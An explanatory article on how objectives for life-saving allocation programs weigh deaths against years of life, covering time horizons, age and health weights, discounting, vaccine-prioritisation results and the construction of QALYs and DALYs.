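# How an AI objective to save lives values age and years of life

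## What does an order to save lives leave undecided?

Donor organs, intensive-care beds and vaccines run short, and someone has to decide who gets them. Computer programs now help with some of these decisions, for instance by ranking patients on a transplant list or sorting casualties after a disaster. Each program has an objective, which is a quantity its designers built or told it to maximise or minimise. "Save as many lives as you can" and "minimise deaths" are incomplete objectives, because a designer still has to decide how much a death counts at each age, how far ahead to look for survivors, and whether a year lived with illness or disability counts in full.

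Health economists faced these questions long before AI researchers did. In *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026) trace the quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY, to the early 1970s. It multiplies each year of life by a health score, on which full health is 1 and being dead is 0. The disability-adjusted life-year, or DALY, followed in 1993 and counts losses, with one DALY equal to one healthy year lost through early death or ill health. A ministry can treat such a figure as one consideration among several, but an optimising program has less room to do so. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper on the duty of states to regulate AI, quotes a definition of the objective function as a "master specification" from which the system's goals and choice of actions follow.

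### A life saved is a death postponed

Everyone dies once, so a rescue can only postpone death. Writers on opposite sides of the rationing debate agree on this. Harris (1987), in *QALYfying the value of life*, attacked counting years but still insisted that "life-saving" always means "death-postponing". Chappell (2015), in *Against “Saving Lives”*, defended counting years and began from the same fact.

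An instruction to "minimise deaths" needs a horizon, the length of time over which survival counts, such as 90 days or five years. Without one, the number of deaths among people now alive is fixed, because each person adds one death to the total whether they die at 20 or at 90. Neither a treatment nor a massacre would change that total, so the objective gives a program no reason to do anything. If the count also includes people not yet born, the program can lower it, but only by preventing births.

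A research group that the World Health Organization helps to coordinate modelled what better care for women and children could achieve in 74 countries by 2035. It reported 147 million child deaths prevented. Treatments such as oral rehydration would prevent 69 million of these by keeping children alive. The other 78 million would not happen because wider use of contraception would mean fewer births. In *How not to count the health benefits of family planning*, Zionts and Millum (2021) object to this accounting, though not to contraception. The model credited family planning with the early deaths that would not occur, but ignored the long, healthy lives that would not occur either. By the same arithmetic, curing infertility does harm, since some of the resulting children will die young. Setting an end date, as this model did, does not settle whose lives to count.

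Counting years instead of deaths creates the opposite problem. Harris pointed out that if what matters is the number of years of life the world contains, the best use of money is to increase the population. To avoid this conclusion, someone who favors counting years has to add that only the years of people who already exist count.

A time horizon gives "minimise deaths" a definite meaning, because the number of deaths in the next 90 days can go up or down. But it also counts a patient who dies on day 91 the same as one who lives another fifty years. Counting any postponement of death as a rescue, with no fixed date, is no better. Chappell imagines giving a billion people one extra second of life each. Judged by the number of deaths postponed, this would be the greatest medical achievement in history, though it would add only a little over 30 years of life in total.

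### One formula for the value of a rescue

The natural alternative is to ask how much life each rescue adds. A life-year is one year of life lived by one person. Life expectancy is the average number of further years that people of a given age and condition live. Lockwood (1988) described total years gained as one measure, though crude and one-sided, of the good that health care does. The philosophical support for counting years comes from the idea that death is bad for a person because of the life it takes away. Broome, in *The Badness of Death and the Goodness of Life*, rejects the answers that a dying person loses "everything" or "nothing" and favours a quantitative answer in between.

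Both ways of counting, by deaths and by years, fit into one expression:

$$V=\sum_{i}\;\sum_{t\le T}\big[p_i(t)-q_i(t)\big]\times a_i(t)\times h_i(t)\times d(t)$$

Here *i* runs over the people helped and *t* over future dates, up to the horizon *T*. The term in brackets is the added chance of being alive: *p* is the person's chance of being alive at date *t* with the rescue, and *q* the chance without it. The age weight *a* makes a year at one age count for more or less than a year at another. The health weight *h* is the score that the QALY uses. The discount factor *d* shrinks as *t* grows if future years count for less than present ones. (The expression covers rescues, where the gain is survival. For a treatment that also improves health, one compares total health-weighted time with and without it.)

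The familiar objectives are settings of this formula.

| Objective | Dates that count | Age weight | Health weight | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths averted | The moment after the rescue | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Survival to day 90 | Day 90 only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Life-years | Every year until the last survivor dies | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| QALYs | Every year until the last survivor dies | 1 | Usually 0 to 1 | 1, or falling over time |

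The rows full of ones also reflect value judgements, though they can look neutral. A health weight of 1 for everybody counts a year in constant pain the same as a year in good health. "Deaths averted", which looks the plainest of the four, gives zero weight to everything that happens after the first moment.

The formula's sums also rest on assumptions. Because it weights outcomes directly by their chances, one extra year for sure is worth as much as a coin flip between two years and none. Turner and colleagues report that people offered gambles over survival consistently depart from that rule. Adding years across people is also a choice. *Productivity and quality-adjusted life years* (2024) proves that a plain, unweighted sum follows if a planner accepts some basic conditions and also agrees that, when everyone is in full health and fully productive, it does not matter who receives an extra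 year. A planner who rejects that last condition needs a different sum.

### Three rescues, four answers

Suppose a hospital can carry out only one of three rescues, and everyone it does not rescue dies immediately. The case and its health weight are invented.

Option A saves four people aged 80, who will each live 6 more years in good health. Option B saves one person aged 30, who will live 50 more healthy years. Option C saves two paralysed people aged 50, who will each live 27 more years, at an assumed health weight of 0.6.

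| Objective | A: four aged 80 | B: one aged 30 | C: two aged 50, paralysed | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths averted | 4 | 1 | 2 | A |
| Life-years | 4 × 6 = 24 | 50 | 2 × 27 = 54 | C |
| QALYs | 24 | 50 | 54 × 0.6 = 32.4 | B |
| Life-years within five years | 4 × 5 = 20 | 5 | 2 × 5 = 10 | A |

Each option ranks first in at least one row, even though the patients are the same in every row. A designer who specified only "save lives" and let the software team pick a convenient measure would have decided who lives without realizing it.

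### The choices behind the numbers

Someone has to decide at least seven things: the unit, the horizon, the age weight, the health weight, the discount rate, the baseline for measuring the gain, and who is counted. Most of these choices can change the answer in the invented case on their own, and several have had a comparable effect in real studies.

The unit used to measure a benefit changes how large it looks. *The benefits of coronavirus suppression*, a cost-benefit analysis of the American response to the first wave of COVID-19, estimated that the response prevented between 940,000 and 1.04 million deaths. It put the benefit at about 14.4 million life-years, or 5.7 to 10.6 million QALYs. Adjusting for the health of the people at risk therefore reduces the number of years by roughly a quarter to three-fifths. An AI program comparing this policy with one that protects healthy children could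 rank the two differently depending on the unit.

A short time horizon can make deaths barely affect a total. *Are lower levels of red blood cell transfusion more cost-effective* analyses a trial that compared a policy of transfusing readily after heart surgery with a more restrictive one. Significantly fewer patients died under the readier policy. Yet QALYs counted to three months were 0.180 in both groups, and the difference of about three and a half quality-adjusted hours favoured the restrictive policy, if anything. Part of the reason is that many survivors were also in poor health. The horizon matters too, because over three months a death can remove at most a quarter of a QALY, however long the patient would have lived. In the invented case, A is the best option in QALYs with a horizon of up to 20 years, C is best from then until a little past 32 years, and B is best after that.

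Age weights can enter explicitly or implicitly. *Economic impact of biomarker-based aging interventions on healthcare costs and individual value* (2025) uses a related formula, in which the value of a year at each age depends partly on wages, working hours and leisure. The paper's later version shows how much such weights can matter. Its most effective scenario yields 5.32 QALYs per person, worth 0.5 to 1.6 million Swiss francs at conventional prices per QALY but 3.2 million with the formula's own weights for survival and health.

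*Integrating equity and productivity in health evaluation* (2026) instead values each person's whole lifetime on a curve that flattens as it rises, so a year added to a short life counts for more than a year added to a long one. The square root is one such curve. If every year is treated as healthy, it scores the three rescues at 3.47 for B, 3.41 for C and 1.32 for A, whereas plain life-years put C first. Whether the young should have that advantage is a contested moral question.

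The health weight decides between B and C. At a weight of 0.6, the paralysed patients rank lower, and they would rank higher only if the weight were above 0.93. The effect on whole populations can be just as large. Turner and colleagues cite English figures in which life expectancy at birth is 79.67 years for men and 83.33 for women. Weighting for health lowers these to 68.21 and 68.24, which shrinks the gap from 3.66 years to 0.03. Whether an objective based on these figures distinguishes between the sexes therefore depends largely on whether it weights years of life for health.

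The rate at which future QALYs are discounted can change who is rescued. At 3% a year, B, the one person aged 30, still has the most QALYs, with 25.7 against 22.0 for C and 21.7 for A. At 5%, A, the four people aged 80, has the most, with 20.3 against 18.3 for B and 17.6 for C.

The baseline, meaning what happens without help, is easy to forget in the invented case because everyone there would die at once. Real patients often live for some time without treatment. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) defines the gain from a donor heart as the extra years a recipient lives compared with staying on the waiting list, so a patient who would live one year without the heart and 11 with it gains 10. It also considers another target, the share of patients without a transplant who survive a year on the list. That target favours the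 most urgent patients, some of whom may live only a short time after the operation. In the invented case, if the 30-year-old could live 20 years untreated, B would fall from 50 QALYs to 30, and C would win.

The last choice, the one the family-planning model got wrong, is whom to count. It includes whether to count patients at other hospitals and people who will fall ill next year.

Doctors face all of these choices too, but a doctor can depart from a rule that looks wrong for a particular patient, and other doctors will depart from it differently. An optimising program applies the same weights to every case, including cases its designers never pictured. That is a reason for designers to justify their weights. *Approaches to the Algorithmic Allocation of Public Resources* (Esnaashari, Bright and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 75 papers, most of them in health care, that used algorithms to allocate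 scarce resources to individuals. Only 32% gave any ethical grounds for the goal they optimised, even though the reviewers accepted expert preferences or an existing guideline as grounds.

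## When do saving the most lives and saving the most years conflict?

In the invented hospital case, counting deaths favoured the four people aged 80 and counting years did not. For COVID-19 vaccines, the two goals favoured the same policy. Goldstein, Cassidy and Wachter (2021), in *Vaccinating the Oldest Against Covid-19 Saves Both the Most Lives*, compared age groups in the United States, Germany and South Korea and found that vaccinating the oldest first saved the most lives and the most years of life. This contradicted the common assumption that a program must give up one goal to pursue the other because the old have the highest risk of dying and the young have the most years to lose.

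Ferlazzo (2021), in *Bucknell's Cassidy Confirms Effectiveness of COVID Vaccination Plans in Study*, reports calculations that assume the vaccine works equally well at every age. Doses given to 90-year-olds would save three times as many lives as the same number given to 80-year-olds, and more than 80 times as many as the same number given to 50-year-olds. The advantage is smaller when measured in years of life. In the United States, a dose given at 90 saves twice as many years as one given at 75, and six times as many as one given at 50. *Fairness and efficiency considerations in COVID-19 vaccine allocation strategies* also reports a larger benefit from vaccinating older people. Vaccinating 1,000 Americans aged 65 to 74 saves about 6.5 years of life, compared with 2.1 for 1,000 front-line workers.

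Suppose an older and a younger group compete for the same treatment. Saving the most lives favours the older group while saving the most years favours the younger only if treating the older group averts more deaths, but the number of times as many is smaller than the number of times as long a rescued younger person goes on to live. In the hospital case, treating the 80-year-olds instead of the 30-year-old averts four times as many deaths, but the 30-year-old lives more than eight times as long afterwards, so the goals conflict. They don't conflict for vaccines at ages 90 and 50, because vaccinating the 90-year-olds averts over 80 times as many deaths, and no 50-year-old has 80 times as many years left as a 90-year-old.

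Saving the most lives and saving the most years can also both favor treating the young, if treating them averts more deaths. *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care through simulation* tested several rules for allocating scarce ventilators. The age-based rule saved the most lives and the most life-years, and rules that saved more lives on average also saved more years.

### Why risk usually outweighs the shorter life

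The 2021 paper included a general but indirect proof, so the result in the three countries was not a coincidence. *Can AI Do Formal Demography?* (Goldstein and Wachter, 2026) gives a shorter proof, which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 proposed when Goldstein asked it to simplify the original.

The death rate at age *x* is μ(x), and remaining life expectancy at that age is *e*(x). If a treatment cuts everyone's risk of dying by the same proportion, the deaths it averts per person treated are proportional to μ(x). Each averted death adds *e*(x) years on average, so the years saved per person treated are proportional to μ(x)*e*(x). For a vaccine, both results also require the disease to cause the same fraction of all deaths at every age.

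The theorem is that this product rises or stays constant with age wherever the reciprocal of the death rate, 1/μ, is convex from that age onwards. The reciprocal is how much longer someone would live on average if their death rate stayed at today's level. A convex curve bends upwards, so a falling one drops steeply at first and then levels off.

The first step of the proof rewrites life expectancy. The number of people dying at age *y* equals the death rate times the number still alive, so the number alive equals deaths multiplied by 1/μ(y). Adding up the people alive at every later age gives the total years lived, and dividing by the number alive at *x* gives life expectancy:

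$$e(x)=\text{average of }\frac{1}{\mu(y)}\text{ over the ages }y\text{ at which people alive at }x\text{ will die}$$

The second step uses convexity. A convex curve never dips below a straight line that touches it, so for every later age *y*,

$$\frac{1}{\mu(y)}\ge\frac{1}{\mu(x)}\left[1-\frac{\mu'(x)}{\mu(x)}(y-x)\right]$$

where μ′ is the slope of the death rate. Now average both sides over the ages at death. The left side becomes *e*(x), by the first step. On the right, the average of *y* − *x* is the average time people still have to live, which is also *e*(x). After multiplying through by μ(x), the inequality reads

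$$\mu(x)e(x)+\frac{\mu'(x)}{\mu(x)}e(x)-1\ge 0$$

The third step is to show that the left side has the same sign as the slope of the product μ(x)*e*(x). Life expectancy changes with age at the rate μ(x)*e*(x) − 1, because living through a year uses up that year, but surviving its risks adds some expectancy back. By the product rule, the slope of μ(x)*e*(x) is therefore μ(x) times the left side. This slope cannot be negative, which completes the proof.

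The Gompertz model, a standard description of adult mortality, meets the condition at every age. Its death rate, μ(x) = αe^(βx), grows by a fixed percentage each year. With Goldstein and Wachter's illustrative values, α = 0.00005 and β = 0.1, the rate doubles about every seven years. The "frozen" life expectancy is 135 years at age 50, 50 years at 60, 18 at 70, 7 at 80 and 2.5 at 90. Each drop is smaller than the one before, as convexity requires.

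At age 50 the death rate is 0.0074 a year and remaining life expectancy is 22.6 years, so the product is 0.17. At 80 the rate is 0.149 and life expectancy is 4.5 years, which gives 0.67. (In rich countries the death rate at 80 is lower, nearer 0.07.) The 80-year-old has a fifth of the remaining years but twenty times the risk, so treating them saves four times as many years. Weighting years by health would reverse the order only if it counted the older group's years at less than a quarter of the younger group's. Discounting would widen the gap, since more of the younger group's years lie far in the future.

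The comparison is per person treated. A planner deciding who should get the next vaccine dose, for example, needs to know the benefit per dose, not the total for each age group. *Risk factor targeting for vaccine prioritization during the COVID-19 pandemic* simulated vaccination by age over six months. Vaccinating people aged 60 to 69 averted the most DALYs in total, 39,000, against 20,000 for those aged 80 and over, but the younger group had nearly three times as many people. For every 1,000 people vaccinated, the simulation averted 15.5 DALYs at 80 and over and 10.6 at 60 to 69.

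### Mortality patterns that break the rule

The theorem fails where death rates are roughly flat, because the years left shrink with age while the risk of death hardly rises. The Gompertz–Makeham model includes a constant background death rate for causes that strike at any age. The product of the death rate and the years left falls until about age 34 with a background rate of 0.005 a year, and until about age 52 with a rate of 0.02.

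How much this matters depends on the background rate. With the same α and β, a background rate of 0.005 gives a product of about 0.24 at age 20, 0.22 at 34 and 0.68 at 80, so the dip is shallow and the product is still much higher for the old. A rate of 0.02 gives about 0.64 at age 20, 0.48 at 52 and 0.71 at 80. At that rate, a program that maximised years would treat the 80-year-old first, then the 20-year-old, then the 52-year-old, while one that minimised deaths would treat them from oldest to youngest.

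Convexity of 1/μ is sufficient for the product to rise with age, but not necessary. With the lower background rate, 1/μ is convex only above about age 46, yet the product already rises from 34. Goldstein and Wachter also give the exact condition, which is that the curvature of 1/μ, weighted by the years people live beyond each age and summed over all later ages, must not be negative. This condition is harder to use because it needs a full life table, not just the death rates.

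*Optimal vaccination age varies across countries* (Pifarré i Arolas, Acosta and Myrskylä, 2021) repeated the COVID-19 calculation for 40 countries, using deaths recorded up to January 2021. Vaccinating the oldest saved the most years in 28 of them but not in the other 12. In Peru, the years saved per vaccination peaked at age 70, and a dose at 55 already saved as many years as one in the oldest group. In Chile, the peak was at 90. Using excess deaths instead of confirmed ones changed the number of exceptions but did not eliminate them. Saving the most lives and saving the most years therefore often agree, as they do in the United States, Germany and South Korea, but a designer still has to check each country.

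The Spanish flu of 1918 killed many young adults. *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions and Health Improvements* compares vaccines against a second COVID-like pandemic and a second Spanish flu, each lasting one year. The same cut in the death rate adds more life expectancy in the Spanish flu case, because the people saved have longer to live. If young adults also died at the highest rate, saving the most lives and saving the most years would both put them first.

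### Delays, risky treatments and organs

Goldstein and Wachter say their result applies only to treatments that work immediately, cut everyone's risk of dying by the same proportion, and cost no more for one age group than for another. The people these treatments save must also have an ordinary life expectancy afterwards. Many medical treatments fail at least one of these conditions.

The benefits of cancer screening and preventive drugs come after a delay, and some patients die of something else in the meantime. In the Gompertz example without background deaths, 88% of 50-year-olds survive ten years but only 8% of 80-year-olds do. Surgery and intensive care have their own dangers, which grow with age. The table below shows the effects of invented treatments on 10,000 people of each age. The first removes a tenth of one year's risk of death, with the death rate at each age used as the risk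 for that year. The others delay that benefit by ten years, or add an operation that kills one of the 50-year-olds and 130 of the 80-year-olds.

| Treatment | Deaths averted, age 50 | Deaths averted, age 80 | Years gained, age 50 | Years gained, age 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate and safe | 7 | 149 | 168 | 671 |
| Benefit after ten years | 18 | 31 | 264 | 64 |
| Immediate but risky | 6 | 19 | 145 | 86 |

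In the first row, the 80-year-olds come first on both deaths averted and years gained. In the other two rows, they still come first on deaths averted, but the 50-year-olds gain more years. A long enough delay or a dangerous enough operation would end the conflict again, because the treatment would then also avert more deaths among the young than among the old.

The condition that survivors have an ordinary life expectancy matters for the sickest patients. If the people a treatment saves were already frail, they gain fewer years than the life table suggests. This can shift the comparison of years saved toward either age group, depending on which has the frailer survivors.

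Donated organs are a different case because they last for years. Suppose an organ would work for 15 years, and two candidates, aged 50 and 80, would both die immediately without it. Either transplant averts one death, but an 80-year-old with four or five years to live would leave most of the organ's working life unused, while the 50-year-old could use much more of it. The product μ(x)*e*(x) does not measure the years a transplant adds. Anyone who writes an objective for transplant allocation therefore has to choose between counting lives and counting years.

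### When treating one person protects another

Vaccines can also protect people who never receive them. Dushoff, Colijn and colleagues (2021), in *Transmission dynamics are crucial to COVID-19 vaccination policy*, accepted the arithmetic of the 2021 paper but objected to its title. The calculation counts only how a vaccine directly protects its recipient from death. It leaves out the infections that vaccinating one front-line worker may prevent in many other people, some of them old.

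Two simulations that include transmission differ on whom to vaccinate first, but in both, the order that prevented the most deaths also prevented the most years lost. Bubar, Reinholt and colleagues (2021), in *Model-informed COVID-19 vaccine prioritization strategies by age and serostatus*, compared five orders of priority. The best one depended on the basic reproduction number, R₀, the average number of people whom one case infects when nobody is immune. At an R₀ of 1.3 or more, with American data, starting with people aged 60 and over reduced both deaths and years lost the most. At 1.2 or less, starting with ages 20 to 49 did better on both. Bouros, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritising older individuals for COVID-19 booster vaccination*, modelled booster doses in eight countries, including Britain, Canada, Sierra Leone and Syria. Vaccinating the oldest first was best for both deaths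 and years lost in all eight.

Feng, Tian and Zhou (2025), in *Dynamic Vaccine Prioritization via Non-Markovian Final-state Optimization*, found a conflict between saving the most lives and saving the most years. Their program allocates each day's doses by predicting how the epidemic will end. When set to minimise deaths, it started with people aged 70 and over in most of the countries they simulated. When set to minimise years of life lost, it mostly started with people in their forties, fifties or sixties, and never with those aged 70 and over.

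Part of the disagreement probably comes from the options each study compared. Bubar and colleagues treated everyone over 60 as one group, so they could not tell whether people in their sixties should be vaccinated before people in their eighties. The 2025 program could separate these ages, but it picks each day's best allocation without planning for later doses, so its schedule is not always the best overall. Vaccinating the oldest first looks like a sound rule for preventing deaths when transmission is high, but it is a less secure rule for saving years of life than the 2021 theorem suggests.

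A planner also needs to know how much the order of vaccination matters. In *When is vaccine prioritization worth optimizing?*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) take a fixed supply, enough for 30% of the population, and compute the gap in final infections or deaths between the best and worst ways of allocating it by age. Sometimes the gap is small even though vaccination itself prevents a lot of illness. For infections, this happens at middling values of R₀, where vaccinating the people who spread the disease works about as well as vaccinating those who benefit most directly. A planner could then use a simple rule with little loss.

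The paper also measures how much pursuing one goal sets back the other. It counts the infections that result from the allocation that minimises deaths, and expresses the excess as a share of the infections the best allocation would have prevented. It then does the same for deaths under the allocation that minimises infections. Over a range of R₀, pursuing either goal worsens the result on the other. Towards the lower end of that range, minimising deaths saves slightly more lives but allows many more infections. Minimising infections leads to more deaths towards the upper end. Based on early COVID-19 data, most of the ten countries studied fell inside the range.

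These results compare infections with deaths, not lives with years, but they are still relevant because death counts and life-year counts both weight infections by age, in different ways. The paper also shows that the optimal allocation can be sensitive to small changes in R₀. In one setting, the allocation that minimised deaths switched from a mixture of ages to direct protection of older people as R₀ passed 1.717. Nobody knows R₀ that precisely early in an outbreak. The two plans lead to equally many deaths at that threshold, so near it, the program's output would determine which of two very different groups is protected for almost no difference in its score.

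### An age weight inside a working optimiser

All the objectives so far weighted age only implicitly, through risk and remaining years. *Age structure alters optimal hospital allocation for reducing tuberculosis fatalities* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds an explicit age weight. It models where South Korea should put a fixed number of hospitals to minimise deaths from tuberculosis, which mostly kills people over 70 there. In the model, a patient's chance of dying falls as the density of hospitals in their district rises. A program repeatedly shifts a little hospital capacity between two random districts and keeps the change if the total falls. The data for 2022 covered 124 districts, 314 hospitals and 886 deaths, all among people aged 40 and over. Kwon and colleagues had to estimate the ages of patients in each district from provincial figures, so the local detail is approximate.

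Letting risk vary by age changed little by itself. The minimum number of deaths and the overall pattern of hospitals were similar, though some districts gained or lost, depending largely on how many patients over 80 they had relative to their hospital needs.

The researchers weighted deaths by age using a straight line across five age groups, which they could tilt towards the young or the old. They scaled the weights so that the total for the existing hospitals stayed at 886. At the extreme tilt towards the young, the definition implies that a death at 40 to 49 counts as about 5.6 deaths, one at 70 to 79 as 1.4, and one at 80 or over as roughly zero. The best locations changed, although the number of hospitals and the modelled effect of a hospital on each patient stayed the same. Some districts lost hospitals and still improved their weighted score, because deaths among their oldest patients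 counted for almost nothing.

With equal weights, the program cut the total from 886 to about 768, or 13%. With the extreme weight towards the young, it reached about 732, or 17%. The second total weights deaths by age, so it can be lower without fewer people dying. The equal-weight solution already has the fewest deaths that the model allows, so the other arrangement of hospitals cannot save more people and may save fewer. The minimised score was highest near equal weights and fell when the researchers shifted the weights in either direction. A developer who tuned the age weight to get the lowest "fatalities" would therefore move away from counting every death equally without saving any more people.

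## How do official measures turn deaths into years?

Kwon and colleagues made up their age weights to see how the map of hospitals would change. The weights in official health measures come from surveys, life tables and expert consultations, and they affect real budgets. Agencies that decide which treatments to pay for, mostly in richer countries, count QALYs gained, while researchers who compare the harm from different diseases worldwide use DALYs lost. A developer could use either measure as the objective for a medical program, but would inherit decisions that other people made for other purposes.

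### From a questionnaire to a QALY

A QALY calculation starts with a description of someone's health. Many researchers use the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the current version, people pick one of five levels for each, from no problems to extreme problems. That gives 5⁵, or 3,125, possible health states.

A "value set" then converts each state into a health weight. To build one, researchers use a method called time trade-off. They ask members of the public to imagine living in a particular state for ten years and then dying, and ask how many of those years they would give up to spend the rest in full health. *Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn's disease* gives the example of someone who would give up two years. That person treats eight healthy years as equal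 to ten years in the state, so the state's weight is 8/10, or 0.8.

Some people would rather die immediately than spend ten years in the worst states. The basic method can't capture this, because giving up all ten years only brings the weight down to 0. *Introducing the composite time trade-off* describes how to fix this by adding years of full health before the bad ones, which gives people more time to trade. Suppose someone thinks ten healthy years followed by ten bad ones would be only as good as living five healthy years and then dying. The bad years cancel out five good ones, so the weight is −5/10, or −0.5. A program that maximised QALYs would count keeping a patient alive in such a state as a loss.

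*A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026) describes the new British value set, which used 1,200 interviews covering 102 health states and a statistical model to supply the weights for the other states. The scores run from −0.567 to 1. *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) reports that 1.2% of adults in a 2017 English health survey gave answers that score below zero.

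Cheng and colleagues also scored the same answers with an older value set for England, whose lowest score is −0.285. For people who rated their own health as very bad, the average was 0.243 with the new value set and 0.313 with the old one. Ten more years at those averages would be worth 2.4 or 3.1 QALYs. The difference comes entirely from whom the researchers interviewed for each value set, how they asked and how they modelled the replies.

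The last step is to multiply each weight by the time spent in that state. Suppose a patient would live three years at a weight of 0.6 without a drug, and five years at 0.8 with it. The drug adds (5 × 0.8) − (3 × 0.6) = 2.2 QALYs.

As Turner and colleagues explain, this multiplication assumes that people would trade the same share of their remaining life however long it is. Someone who would give up two years out of ten should also be willing to give up eight out of forty. They also warn against treating everyone without the disease as perfectly healthy. Average health declines with age, so doing this overstates the benefit of a longer life. Correcting for the decline makes the estimate more realistic, but it further lowers the value of saving older people, which is already lower because they have fewer years left. An objective can therefore count a year at 85 for less than a year at 35 even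 if its designer set every age weight to 1.

### What Britain pays for a QALY

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses treatments for the health service in England. It divides the extra cost of a treatment by the extra QALYs. If the drug above costs £66,000 more than current care, each extra QALY costs £30,000.

NICE long used a threshold of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. It now uses £25,000 to £35,000 in its technology appraisals, which cover medicines and some other treatments, and expects to approve three to five more medicines a year as a result. The government decided on the increase, and in March 2026 it also gave ministers a limited power to set the standard threshold in future. NICE's committees also consider factors other than cost per QALY, such as the quality of the evidence.

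NICE doesn't value every QALY equally either. For very rare diseases, its threshold is £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY. For severe conditions, it multiplies the QALYs gained by 1.2 or 1.7, depending on how much healthy life patients stand to lose. A multiplier of 1.2 would reduce the example drug's cost per QALY from £30,000 to £25,000, and a multiplier of 1.7 to about £17,600.

Since 27 August 2026, NICE has required the new value set for its standard analyses of treatments for adults. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) describes how the new weights would have affected 39 past decisions. The cost per QALY of cancer medicines would have fallen by a median of 12%, making them better value. It would have risen by a median of 59% for non-cancer medicines that improved quality of life without extending life, such as treatments for migraine, eczema and ulcerative colitis.

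This is probably because the new weights for ill health were generally higher. Suppose a state's weight rises from 0.6 to 0.7. An extra year in that state is then worth 0.7 QALYs instead of 0.6, but restoring someone in that state to full health for a year gains 0.3 instead of 0.4. Revising the value set therefore shifted the balance from relieving illness towards extending life, although nobody intended this and the treatments worked as before.

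### The two parts of a DALY

The DALY adds years of life lost to early death (YLL) to years lived with disability (YLD):

$$\text{DALY}=\text{YLL}+\text{YLD}$$

$$\text{YLL}=\sum_a N(a)\times L(a)\qquad\qquad \text{YLD}=P\times DW$$

*N(a)* is the number of deaths at age *a*. *L(a)* is the loss function, a table of the years counted as lost for a death at each age. *P* is the number of people living with a condition, and *DW* is its disability weight, which runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state equivalent to death. "Disability" here includes any loss of health, even a short illness.

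Suppose that in one year a disease kills 100 people in their early forties and another 1,000 people live with it at a disability weight of 0.2. If the loss function assigns 49.73 years to each death at that age, the disease causes 4,973 YLL and 200 YLD, for a total of 5,173 DALYs.

Researchers used to calculate YLD by multiplying the number of new cases by the disability weight and by how long the condition lasts. *WHO methods and data sources for global burden of disease estimates 2000-2011* (Mathers and Stevens, 2013) explains why the World Health Organization (WHO) switched to counting everyone who currently has the condition. Countries usually have better data on how many people are ill than on how many fall ill each year and for how long. The new method also counts the loss at the age when people experience it, whereas the old one counted all the lifelong effects of being born deaf at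 age 0.

Since the change, a death's lost years are all counted in the year it happens, while a disability is counted year by year. A death at 20 adds about 70 years to this year's DALYs. Someone who goes blind at 20 adds only a fraction of a year now, and the same fraction every year until they die. A program designed to minimise this year's DALYs would therefore give very little weight to preventing blindness. To correct this, its designer would have to add up the DALYs over many years or go back to the older method.

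Many people also have several conditions at once, and adding the weights could count more than one year of health lost per year lived. Researchers instead multiply the shares of health that each condition leaves. Someone with conditions weighted 0.2 and 0.3 keeps 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 of a healthy year, so the combined weight is 0.44 instead of 0.5. In earlier WHO estimates, this kind of correction reduced YLD by 6% overall and by 11% for people aged 60 and over.

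### How many years does a death cost?

The loss function determines how much a death counts at each age. *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments* (von der Lippe, Devleesschauwer and colleagues, 2020) describes three ways to choose it. One is to pick a fixed age, such as 75, and count the years between it and the age at death. A death at 74 counts as one lost year and a death at 76 counts as none, so a program using this measure would get no credit for preventing deaths after 75. Another is to use a country's own life expectancy at each age, as Scotland, Austria and Estonia have done. The third is to use an ideal life expectancy that applies to everyone.

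The Global Burden of Disease study, which introduced the DALY, measured the years lost to a death against an ideal life expectancy. Its 1990 edition set life expectancy at birth to 82.5 years for women, close to the highest then observed, and 80 for men. The researchers assumed that biology accounted for at least 2.5 years of the gap between the sexes, so a girl's death at birth counted for 2.5 years more than a boy's. The 2010 edition used 86 years for both sexes, based on the lowest death rate observed at each age in any country with more than 5 million people.

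Some experts told the WHO that this was still too low, because even the lowest observed death rates include preventable deaths. By 2013, Japanese women had a life expectancy of 87.1 years, already above the supposed ideal. The WHO therefore used 91.9 years, the life expectancy that the United Nations projected for women in Japan and South Korea in 2050. The table uses Mathers and Stevens' figures to compare the standards without discounting or age weights.

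| Age at death | 1990 study, men | 1990 study, women | 2010 study | WHO, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 79.9 | 82.4 | 86.0 | 91.9 |
| 20–24 | 58.0 | 60.6 | 63.9 | 69.6 |
| 40–44 | 38.2 | 41.1 | 44.2 | 49.7 |
| 60–64 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 25.6 | 30.3 |
| 80–84 | 6.3 | 7.6 | 9.3 | 12.5 |

A higher life expectancy adds more years of life lost (YLL) for a newborn's death than for an 80-year-old's, but the 80-year-old's total grows by a much larger proportion. This changes the exchange rate between lives, meaning the number of deaths in one group that count the same as one death in another. About 11 deaths at ages 80 to 84 equal one newborn death with the 1990 table for women, compared with about seven with the WHO table. For the same 2011 deaths, the WHO table raises the share of YLL at ages 70 and over from 12% to 16%.

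Different organisations still use different tables. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, which leads the Global Burden of Disease study, kept the method of combining the lowest observed death rates, according to its *Global Burden of Disease Study 2019 (GBD 2019) Reference Life Table*. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories*, from the study's 2023 edition, again multiplies deaths by a standard life expectancy at each age. Australia's official burden study uses the 2010 table, according to *Quantifying years of life lost in Australia*. Anyone who reports YLL should therefore say which table they used.

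Using one standard for every country assumes that a death at 40 is the same loss in Chad as in Japan. Turner and colleagues defend this for comparisons between countries. If each country used its own life expectancy, a death in a poor country would count for less because people there already die young.

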